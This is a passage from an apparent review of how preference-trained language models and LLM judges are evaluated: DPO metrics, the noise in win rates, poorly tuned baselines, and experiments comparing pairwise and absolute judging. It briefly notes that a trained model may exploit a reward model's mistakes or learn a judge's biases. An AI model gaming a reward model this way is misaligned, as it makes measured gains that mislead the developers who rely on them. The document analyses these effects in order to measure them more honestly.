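Accuracy is easier to interpret than the margin or the loss. It shows whether the model has learned to order pairs like those in the dataset, and it doesn't change when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. Zhang and Ranganath object that the model may hardly ever write the answers in those pairs, and their objection applies to all three metrics.

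A growing margin can also hide that both answers are becoming less likely. Fan and colleagues plot the rewards during training with AlphaDPO, a rival method. The preferred answers keep higher rewards than the rejected ones, but both rewards fall, so some probability must be moving to answers outside the dataset.

Training towards too large a margin can make a model worse. Fan and colleagues rescale the margin to run from −1 to 1 and train the model towards a target value. On one dataset, a target of 0.35, higher than 95% of the pairs' margins before training, gave a length-controlled win rate of 57.5%. When they raised the target above 99.9% of the initial margins, the model began to repeat itself and its win rate was 19.2%, below the 24.0% it had before preference learning.

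Imai and colleagues use a simpler "preference margin", the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained model assigns to the two answers. It involves no random sampling and no judge, so it is exactly repeatable. Researchers can also break it down by rater group. On two datasets with rater information, the margin was often lower for the education groups with the fewest raters, which a plain average over all pairs did not show. Answer length complicates comparisons between groups because a long answer usually has a lower total log-probability than a short one. Without a length correction, a group that prefers short answers will tend to have larger margins. Comparing two models on the same group's pairs avoids most of this problem.

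The validation loss depends on β as well as on the model. If the preferred answer's log-ratio is 20 higher than the rejected answer's, the loss is 0.60 with β = 0.01 and 0.37 with β = 0.04, although the probabilities are identical. Comparing losses between methods can be meaningless. In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) derive a version of DPO that adds up one loss term per token, where ordinary DPO has a single term for the whole answer. Before any training, the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for ordinary DPO and about 139 for the token-level version on a 200-token pair, even though the model is the same.

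An average reward-model score comes closer to what a developer wants to know, because a reward model can score answers that the trained model has just written. The score has no natural zero or unit, so scores from different reward models aren't comparable. If the same reward model was used in training, a higher score shows that the optimisation worked, but the language model may have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A reward model trained on other data is a better check, although it can share some of the same biases.

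The last of these metrics is the distance from the starting model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{trained}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Researchers estimate KL divergence by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging the log-ratio of the trained and starting models' probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers half the time, and training changes the split to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.37, whether the model now favours the better or the worse answer. KL therefore measures how much the model changed, but not whether it improved. It is most useful beside a measure of quality, since a method that reaches the same win rate with a smaller change has probably disturbed fewer of the model's other abilities.

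The quantity inside the formula's brackets is DPO's implicit reward divided by β. The average implicit reward of a model's own answers is therefore β times the KL divergence, which is never negative. This average can mislead, because it would be positive even for a model that had learned to write nonsense.

### Which metrics find good settings

Mahadik and colleagues tested how well the judge-free metrics predict benchmark results. They first trained five sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then ran DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs and varied its two main settings, β and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. They tried 10 to 18 combinations at each model size, 70 in total.

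Mahadik and colleagues tested each finished model on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks that used an LLM judge: Arena-Hard v2.0, MT-Bench, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and an Elo score from comparisons with a pool of other models. The other seven were static benchmarks, such as GSM8K, with fixed correct answers or automatic checks. They put the scores on a common scale and averaged them within each group.

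The regret from relying on a metric is 0 if the metric picks the best setting in the grid and 1 if it picks the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones. At the smallest size, this choice was the worst setting in the grid for chat.

The effect of β on the loss doesn't explain this failure. When the team ranked learning rates separately for each value of β, the correlation between a lower loss and a higher overall benchmark score still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size. For preference accuracy on the training pairs, the correlations were 0.95 and 1.00 for the two smallest models, but −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 for the others. These figures are rough because the team tested only a few learning rates for each value of β.

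The benchmarks also disagreed about which settings were best, and the static ones disagreed much more:

| Model size | Average rank correlation between chat benchmarks | Average rank correlation between static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 |

This contrast is partly expected, because the static benchmarks are designed to test different abilities, while the chat benchmarks all rely on the same judge's preferences. Replacing the Qwen judge with Gemma hardly changed the chat ranking for the four larger models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, so the agreement isn't specific to one judge. For the 0.6B model, the two judges' rankings had a correlation of −0.27, perhaps because its answers differed too little for the judges to separate them. Mahadik and colleagues acknowledge that their judges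 may share biases. If both prefer long answers, for example, all four chat benchmarks will agree on the settings that produce them.

At the 8B scale, the best learning rate for static benchmarks was ten times the best one for chat, so the choice of benchmark affects which model a developer ends up with.

### How much a win rate varies by chance

Even with a perfect judge, a win rate depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. If each prompt ends in a win or a loss, the standard error is

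$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the win rate and *n* the number of prompts. Near 50%, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts give a standard error of 1.8 points, and 500 prompts give 2.2. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction. Ties and graded verdicts make the error somewhat smaller.

Comparing two models against the same baseline involves two such errors. If they are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points with 805 prompts and 3.2 points with 500. One model has to lead by about 4.9 or 6.2 points, respectively, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

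Many claimed gains are smaller than that. Fan and colleagues compare their method with ordinary DPO and with AlphaDPO, its closest rival. The leads of their method on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Over AlphaDPO, raw | Over AlphaDPO, length-controlled | Over DPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.9 | 0.9 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, second dataset | −0.6 | −1.2 | 5.6 |
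| Gemma 2 9B | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the large leads over DPO, but it could plausibly explain the smaller leads over AlphaDPO. The 3.9-point gain, which the paper describes as a 12.0% relative improvement, is about 1.6 standard errors by the simple formula.

A paired analysis can be more precise because both models answer the same prompts. Suppose both models beat the baseline on 322 of the 805 prompts and both lose on another 322. Of the remaining 161 prompts, only model A beats the baseline on 100 and only model B does on 61. Their win rates are 52.4% and 47.6%. If the two rates are treated as independent, the 4.8-point difference is 1.9 standard errors and just misses significance. A paired calculation takes into account that the 644 prompts with the same result for both models don't indicate which is better. This gives a standard error of 1.6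 points, so the difference is 3.1 standard errors.

Readers can't do this calculation from two published win rates because it requires the verdict on each prompt. Imai and colleagues did it for their raw win rates. Their method's gain over DPO on the PRISM dataset, from 51.1% to 62.3%, was significant. The same version of the method had a significant loss on another dataset, where the win rate fell from 69.3% to 58.2%, but the abstract mentions only the gain.

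These calculations cover only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Retraining the same model with the data in a different order can also change the result, and adding prompts doesn't reduce that variation.

### Poorly tuned baselines

Mahadik and colleagues' results also show how much a DPO baseline can depend on its settings. At 4B, the gap between the best and worst of 16 settings was about 295 Elo points, so the best model would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the fine-tuned starting model by 176 points, which corresponds to a win probability of 73.3%. The worst settings made the model worse than the starting model.

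The 16 settings covered an eightfold range of learning rates and an eightfold range of β. The 295-point gap is between the extremes of the grid, so it is larger than a typical difference, and some of it may be luck because each setting had only one training run. The choice of prompts can't explain much of the gap. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so even 500 prompts against a single opponent would give a standard error of only about 16 Elo points.

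A method can therefore appear to beat DPO by a wide margin if its inventors tune it carefully and run DPO with unsuitable settings. Copying settings from another paper is risky because settings that work well for one dataset or model size can work badly for another. Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine of the combinations with a different preference dataset, UltraFeedback. For the 8B and 14B models, the best combination on the first dataset was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. The ranking of the nine combinations on chat benchmarks was also negatively correlated between the two smallest models and the three largest.

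Unequal tuning can also create an advantage when no setting is better than another. Fan and colleagues list three values of β that researchers search for DPO. For SimPO, a DPO variant that doesn't use the starting model as a reference, they list four values of β and six of a second setting, which makes 24 combinations. Suppose all 24 were equally good and each had an independent error of 1.76 points. If researchers chose the combination with the highest benchmark score, that score would on average be 3.4 points too high, compared with 1.5 points for the best of three. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because all the models answer the same prompts and their errors are correlated.

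A fair comparison tunes each method to a similar extent, on prompts that aren't in the final test. He et al. use language models to choose a separate β for every preference pair. They compared this method with DPO after tuning DPO's β, and report that their method had the higher length-controlled win rate on two of four models. This result is modest, but it is more informative than a large lead over default settings because the baseline was tuned.

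Fully tuning every baseline takes a lot of compute, so Mahadik and colleagues looked for a way to use less. They found that the ranking of settings after 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. A researcher could therefore start many DPO runs and finish only the promising ones.

### Twenty versions of DPO, five runs each

Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with ordinary DPO and 19 alternatives, using the same code and data for each. Li ran each method with five random seeds, which most method papers don't do. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K problems, and Li measured the share of 1,319 test problems that the model answered exactly right.

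With 19 comparisons against DPO, a few will probably look significant by chance. Li therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so a result had to have a *p*-value below 0.0026. Some of the results were:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Difference from DPO | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
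| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

No alternative was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains and that practitioners can use ordinary DPO.

ORPO's 4.1-point lead failed the corrected test, so the experiment can't rule out gains of that size. DPO's accuracy varied so much between seeds that an alternative would have needed a lead of roughly six points to pass. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but this doesn't fit the spreads in the table.

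The software also had a bug that kept it from passing the seed to the component that orders the training data, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses on all five seeds. It is unclear what the spread in their accuracy measures. After fixing the bug, Li retrained a few methods with three seeds each. IPO then scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6, so the difference looks real but modest.

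SimPO's poor result may be partly due to tuning. Li used β = 0.1, while the range Fan and colleagues list for SimPO starts at 2. In their table, SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on all four models.

Li tested mathematics rather than preference, and the results still depended on the test and the size of the model. Five training methods, including two that aren't versions of DPO, differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of problems. At 7B, SimPO had the highest GSM8K score, 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%, although that lead is only about 1.4 standard errors. The untrained 3B model scored 62.9% when the marking program accepted answers in any format, but 10.7% when it accepted only the expected format. Scoring against a correct answer removes the judge's taste from the measurement, but a method can still raise scores by teaching the model to write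 answers in the expected format.

### One paper read closely

Tsai and colleagues report that training raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 31.7% to 45.3%. The trained model also outscored Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. The paper describes its methods in enough detail for readers to judge how meaningful these scores are.

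Direct Nash Optimization is a practical way to approximate a model that no rival beats. In each of three rounds, the model writes five answers to every prompt and GPT-4o adds a sixth. GPT-4o then rates all six from 0 to 6. Pairs whose ratings differ enough become training data for DPO, and the improved model starts the next round.

The 45.3% isn't comparable with figures on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, because Tsai and colleagues replaced both the judge and the baseline. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the baselines were GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. With the same judge and prompts, changing the baseline changed which method ranked higher. After one round, the new method scored 39.0% against GPT-4o, compared with 37.0% for ordinary DPO, but it scored 61.4% against GPT-4-0613, compared with 66.4% for DPO.

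GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, rated all of them, judged the final test and served as one of the baselines. LLM judges can favour models trained on the judges' own output, an effect known as preference leakage, so the trained model may have learned to match GPT-4o's preferences as well as to give better answers. When Llama 3.1 70B Instruct did the rating instead, the gain against the GPT-4o baseline fell from 13.6 points to 8.4. The difference could mean that GPT-4o is a better rater or that, as the judge, it favoured a model trained on its own ratings. Tsai and colleagues note that their experiments can't separate these explanations, because GPT-4o remained the judge.

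Each result comes from a single training run, but the paper gives some indication of how much runs can differ. For experiments on the parts of the method, the team retrained the full version in a slightly different configuration. Its length-controlled win rate was 43.9%, close to the original 45.3%. Its raw win rate was 41.8%, compared with 48.3% in the main run, and its answers were 41% longer. Some of this difference may come from the configuration rather than chance.

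The trained model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, for a raw win rate of 48.3% with a standard error of 1.76 points. For length-controlled win rates, the AlpacaEval software printed standard errors of at most 0.26 points. Tsai and colleagues explain that these smaller errors describe how well the regression fits and exclude the error from having only 805 prompts, so they don't use them to compare models.

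A reader who missed that explanation could badly overestimate the certainty of the 8B model's lead over the 70B model. The length-controlled lead was 3.9 points, 45.3% to 41.4%. With errors of 0.26, that would be more than ten standard errors, but it is only about 1.6 if the true sampling error is about as large as for the raw win rate. The raw lead of 8.3 points is clearer, at 3.4 standard errors, but the 8B model's answers were also twice as long as the 70B model's. The 8B model's 13.6-point improvement over its own starting point is too large for sampling error to explain, so GPT-4o did prefer the trained model's answers.

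Outscoring a larger model from the same family is also less remarkable than it sounds. Tsai and colleagues cite the 2024 paper that introduced SimPO, in which Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% after SimPO training, while Llama 3 70B Instruct had 34.4% on the same public leaderboard. The small model therefore also led with the standard judge and baseline and a different training method. Training on preference pairs can evidently teach a small model to write answers that an LLM judge scores highly, without giving it the knowledge or reasoning ability of a model nine times its size. Tsai and colleagues therefore describe their result as "a benchmark comparison under one protocol, not a ranking".

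## Experiments that give LLM judges both formats

The most direct way to compare the two formats is to have one judge model use both on the same answers. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose scores and choices often disagreed. But a disagreement doesn't show which verdict was wrong. Other experiments add an outside standard, such as human labels or a flaw the researchers put into one answer.

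### Where comparison did better

In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had language models evaluate news summaries and short stories and measured how well the resulting rankings matched human ratings. Their method, PAIRS, sorts texts by comparing them two at a time. They report that it matched the human ratings significantly better than scoring each text alone did.

They also tested whether scores fail only because judges mark more generously or more harshly than people. They adjusted the judge's coherence scores so that each score appeared about as often as it did among human raters. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on summaries, so the judge must also have disagreed with people about individual texts. This disagreement is a reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that the same judge would agree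 with people more when comparing texts.

*SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference. The benchmark tests search tools that look for related mathematics problems, so the judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, decided which of two problems was more relevant to a third. Two of the researchers labelled 200 examples by hand. The judge agreed with them 78.0% of the time when it compared the two problems and 75.0% when it gave each a relevance score. The 95% confidence intervals run from 72% to 83% and from 69% to 81%, so the difference could easily be chance. For problems at least 50 places apart in a ranking of 150, agreement was 86.3% in both formats.

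In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) chose pairwise comparison because absolute scores seemed to miss the effect they were studying. They altered the internal activations of small language models to make answers about climate policy emphasise a particular value more, such as social justice. When a judge, DeepSeek-Chat, chose which of two answers emphasised the value more, it picked the altered model's answer 55–65% of the time. With scores from 0 to 10, the strength of the alteration explained less than 3% of the variation in the scores (R² below 0.03).

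These two results differ less than they appear to. If judged emphasis follows a normal distribution and there are no ties, a 60% win rate means that the two models' averages are 0.36 standard deviations apart. With a gap of that size, even a score as sensitive as the comparison would have an R² of only about 0.03. Differences between questions would lower the R² further, whereas a comparison holds the question fixed. A fairer test would check which answer scored higher on each question. The 0–10 scale did detect larger changes. When the researchers prompted a model to write from the viewpoint of someone who held a value, its score for that value rose by 2.2 points on average.

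### An estimate of the noise

In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) estimated the two kinds of noise in Shah and colleagues' theorem for one LLM judge, Qwen3-14B. Experts rated 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and the model scored each piece five times and compared pairs of pieces. On the experts' scale, the noise was 35.65 points for rankings based on scores and 7.85 for comparisons of pieces one point apart. The paper therefore reports that comparison reduces noise by a factor of 4.5.

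The larger figure comes from dividing the spread of the judge's errors by the slope of the line that relates its scores to the experts' ratings:

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 0.707}{0.028} \approx 35.7$$

A slope of 0.028 means that the judge's score rose by only 0.028 points for each extra point from the experts. The scores contained almost no information about quality, and dividing by a slope so close to zero makes the noise estimate unstable. The reported R² of 0.003 implies that the slope is only about 1.8 standard errors above zero, so the true noise could be half the estimate, or too large to estimate meaningfully.

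Expressed as accuracy, the advantage is modest. Noise of 35.65 means that scores would put two pieces one point apart in the right order 51% of the time, compared with 55% for comparisons. The comparisons also didn't become steadily more accurate as the difference in quality grew:

| Gap in expert rating | Pairs | Accuracy of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 288 | 55.1% |
| 2 points | 209 | 63.5% |
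| 3 points | 125 | 64.4% |
| 4 points | 53 | 56.2% |

If the noise were constant at 7.85, accuracy should reach about 70% at a gap of four points. Accuracy in the last row is lower than predicted, though the row has few pairs, so chance may explain part of the shortfall. But using that row to estimate the noise in comparisons gives 25.5, which shrinks their advantage from 4.5-fold to 1.4-fold. Qwen3-14B judged this writing poorly in both formats, but somewhat less poorly when comparing.

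### Choosing among answers to one prompt

In best-of-n selection, a model writes several answers to a prompt and a judge picks one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tests how well GPT-5 works as the judge when it scores each answer from 0 to 100. The test uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers per prompt and a reference score for each answer.

Over all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable. But when picking from the four answers, GPT-5 achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain over picking at random. (If random picks averaged 0.60 and perfect picks 0.80, a judge whose picks averaged 0.65 would achieve 25%.) It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, not much above the 25% expected by chance.

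An overall correlation can hide this problem because it can be high when a judge recognises only that some prompts get better answers than others. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt deserve 90 and 80, and the judge gives both 90. Two answers to a hard prompt deserve 30 and 20, and the judge gives both 30. The correlation over the four answers is 0.99, but the judge can't identify the better answer to either prompt. In the Arena data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

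Ties made the problem worse. Although the scale had 101 values, GPT-5 used only about 20 of them, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score about two-thirds of the time. The study then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs in both formats:

| | Ties | Accuracy when not tied | Accuracy with ties as half | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
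| Comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score but the reference favoured one. When GPT-5 compared the answers instead, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

This is the strongest result in favour of comparison, with some qualifications. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which raises the overall figures. Comparison didn't always help in stricter tests with four answers and a limited number of calls to the judge. The study accepts the reference scores that came with the dataset, so "best" means best by those scores rather than in the judgement of a known panel of people.

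*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to favour scoring, but it doesn't establish that scoring was better at separating answers to the same prompt. The study covered three programming tasks, with 50 prompts per task and three answers to each prompt. The best judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.81 for translating code between languages and 0.69 for writing code. When the judges compared two answers, they were often wrong and often changed their verdict after the answers swapped places. However, a judge can achieve a higher correlation across prompts by recognising which prompts are difficult, and this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt.

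### Where comparison magnifies a surface difference

GPT-5's ties were a weakness because the answers differed in quality. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite case, in which answers differ only in a feature the judge should ignore. They used three kinds of these features, which they call distractors: an assertive tone, needlessly complex wording, and excessive politeness.

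In their main experiment, a judge first compared or scored two answers from MT-Bench. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to add a distractor, with instructions to keep the answer's facts and mistakes. The judge evaluated the pair again, and the team counted a flip if the rewritten answer now won.

In a separate experiment, every prompt asked a question and gave three formatting instructions that software could check, such as how many paragraphs to write. The judge was asked only to assess how well each answer followed the instructions. The answers in each pair followed all three equally well, so the correct verdict was a tie.

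| Judge | Flips, comparison | Flips, scores | Ties on equal answers, comparison | Ties on equal answers, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% for absolute scores. All three distractors had similar effects, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

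Tripathi and colleagues argue that comparison amplifies small and often unimportant differences. Suppose two answers deserve a 6 out of 7 and an assertive tone makes one seem 0.2 points better. A judge that sees one answer at a time may give each a 6, because 0.2 points is too little to change the score. When the answers appear together, tone is the main difference between them, so a judge looking for a reason to choose is likely to use it. The same effect helps a judge detect small but real differences in quality.

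The low flip rate for scores could mean that distractors have little effect on them or that the scores are too coarse to show the effect. Another test helps separate these explanations. One answer followed all three formatting instructions, while the other sounded assertive but broke one, two or three of them. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions. Accuracy with scores hardly changed, so the scores were fine enough to reflect a real fault and were little affected by tone. This is good evidence for using scores on tasks with clear requirements.

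The flip rates on MT-Bench are harder to interpret. Any rewrite would probably change some close verdicts, and the experiment has no neutral rewrite to measure how many. The rewriting model was also much stronger than some of the models that wrote the original answers, so it may have made their answers clearer as well as more assertive.

The team then used Llama 3.3 70B to rank six models by their MT-Bench answers and rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models to sound assertive. These models rose considerably in the pairwise ranking and less in the score-based ranking. However, even before the rewriting, the score-based ranking had placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six, in the bottom three, while the pairwise ranking had not.

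Results for speech are consistent with the distractor experiment. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) audited six models that judge the quality of spoken audio. When two clips differed only in loudness, the five models that could make comparisons chose the one that was six decibels louder 57.8% of the time, and human listeners chose it 61.2% of the time. One of these models preferred the louder clip even though it gave both clips identical scores. The models also chose a wordier version of the same message 70.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for human listeners, but they didn't consistently score it higher. However, the speaker's emotional tone significantly changed the scores of four of the five models that gave them.

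### Using all of the judge's probabilities

Part of the contest between the formats depends on how researchers read the score. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible number. Researchers usually keep only the most likely one, but they can also take the average of all the possible scores, weighted by probability. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to the scores of two answers:

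| | Score of 6 | Score of 7 | Score of 8 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0% | 60% | 40% | 7 | 7.4 |
| Answer B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 7 | 6.8 |

The most likely scores are equal, but the averages favour A.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a judge's most likely score with the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. It tested four judges on pairs of answers in which human labels identified the better one. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, a set of prompts with one better and one worse answer. On those tied pairs, the averages favoured the better answer 72% of the time, counting tied averages as half. On a scale from 1 to 99, the most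 likely scores still tied on 20% of the pairs.

Averaging also reduced the advantage of comparison. When GPT-4o gave its verdict without first writing an explanation, comparison led scoring by 5.7 points on RewardBench with the most likely outputs (89.7% to 84.0%) and by 2.5 points with averages (90.5% to 88.0%). For smaller judges, scoring was often better. The table gives each format's best accuracy across the two ways of reading the output, with and without an explanation:

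| Judge | RewardBench, single scores | RewardBench, choice | MT-Bench, single scores | MT-Bench, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2% | 69.7% | 81.6% | 75.4% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to be more capable to make use of the second answer. They also tried a format in which the judge is given both answers but scores each one. This raised Mistral's best accuracy on MT-Bench to 80.4%, so some of the small judges' difficulty came from having to output a choice rather than from being given two answers.

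When judges gave absolute scores, asking for an explanation often lowered accuracy because it concentrated their probabilities on one score, so averaging across scores added less information. In pairwise comparisons, however, small judges were less accurate without an explanation. Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, which is worse than guessing.

These findings bear on the distractor experiment. Tripathi and colleagues read the pairwise verdicts directly from the probabilities of A, B and a tie, apparently without an explanation first, which may have put comparison at a disadvantage. They describe their scores as probability-weighted averages, but such averages would rarely be exactly equal, so the tie counts must come from rounded scores. If the flip counts do too, rounding may explain some of the scores' resistance to distractors, because averages that reflect smaller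 differences in quality could also reflect smaller differences in tone.

### Better order or better placement

Comparison spreads items more widely over the scale, which can also make it seem better even when it doesn't order them more accurately. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 machine learning conference submissions from their titles and abstracts. It either rated each paper from 1 to 10 or compared pairs of papers, and the researchers turned the comparisons into Elo ratings on the same scale. The two formats ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations with the human reviewers' scores of 0.42 for direct ratings and 0.41 for Elo.

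The two formats gave very different results, however, when a score of 6 or more meant acceptance. 97% of GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings were between 6 and 8, while the reviewers' average was 5.2. Direct rating therefore rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%.

Huang and Zhou separated how well each method ranked papers from where its scores fell relative to the cutoff. On all 11,513 scored submissions, they set each method's cutoff to reject 59.5% of papers, the share rejected under the reviewers' scores. This left the rankings unchanged, but direct rating's agreement with the reviewers (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.004 to 0.112, above Elo's 0.079. Comparison had helped by placing papers on both sides of the original cutoff, partly because the researchers stretched the Elo ratings to fill the scale from 1 to 10. Direct rating also needed only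 three calls to the judge per paper, compared with 12.5 for Elo.

Even with adjusted cutoffs, both formats were less accurate than rejecting every paper, and a real conference would have to estimate the right rejection rate. But the experiment shows how a judge can rank papers sensibly and still make useless accept-or-reject decisions. Inflated scores do no harm when a study reports only which of two models scored higher, since adding a point to every score leaves the order unchanged. Crowded scores can still be a problem because they produce ties. In the sample of 232, 87 papers shared the highest direct rating, so nobody could have used the direct ratings to select the best 20.

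### Rubrics and checklists

Most of the scores so far came from fairly general instructions, but absolute scoring is strongest when the judge has a detailed rubric. A checklist for the wine-stain question might list four instructions that an answer should include: blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, use detergent and keep the shirt out of the dryer until the mark has gone. A judge that sees each answer separately can still find that answer A includes all four and answer B includes three. The checklist works because its author already knew that the dryer mattered. The SCAN method gets such knowledge by first comparing sample answers.

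A judge can misapply a good rubric. In *RealMath-Eval*, four models marked 224 solutions that high-school students had written to mathematics problems. The models had a reference solution and a rubric that assigned points to each step, and they analysed the steps before giving a mark. They also marked 224 solutions that language models had written in the style of students.

| Judge | Same mark as expert, students | Same mark as expert, model-written | At least 2 points off, students |
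|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% |

A second human marker gave the same mark as the first on 82% of a sample of 50 student solutions and was never two or more points off, so the rubric was clear enough for people. Gemini's most common serious error was giving too much partial credit after a calculation mistake. The results for model-written solutions are more relevant to preference-learning papers, which evaluate text written by models, but even on those solutions the best judge missed the exact mark about a third of the time.

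The experiment had no pairwise version, so it doesn't show that pairwise judgements would have been more accurate. Rubrics can improve pairwise judgements too, as Jayarao and colleagues found for safety questions, so a fair test of the two formats has to use the same rubric for both.

### What each format costs

The cost of comparison grows with the square of the number of models only if every model meets every other. For 500 prompts, with comparisons in both orders, the number of calls to the judge is:

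| New models | Scoring each answer | Comparing with one baseline | Comparing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 190,000 |
| 40 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 780,000 |

Each comparison also contains two answers, so comparing a model with a baseline in both orders makes the judge read about four times as much answer text as scoring does, if the answers are of similar length. This increase is substantial but manageable, and the ratio doesn't grow with the number of models.

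If a judge's preferences are transitive, researchers can rank *N* items without comparing every pair, because a standard sorting method needs only on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons. Liu and colleagues use such a method and explore alternative orders when the judge is uncertain. For large collections, they first rank a sample and then find each remaining item's place within it, so the number of comparisons grows only linearly. These shortcuts depend on the judge being reasonably consistent. In a side experiment, Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama 3 models violated transitivity in 8–11% of the cases checked.

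Georgiev and colleagues used a Swiss tournament, which pairs items with similar records in each round. For 150 items, 20 rounds reduced the number of comparisons from 11,175 to 1,500, and agreement with the human labels fell only from 79.0% to 78.0%. Scoring each item once would have taken 150 calls. Huang and Zhou's Swiss tournament, which had eight rounds, was much less successful. Its ranking of papers had a correlation of just 0.08 with the reviewers' scores.

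### Results by condition

| Condition | Format that did better | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge choosing between two answers to one prompt | Comparison | *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*: 61.2% of the possible gain, against 21.1% | Takes its reference scores as given |
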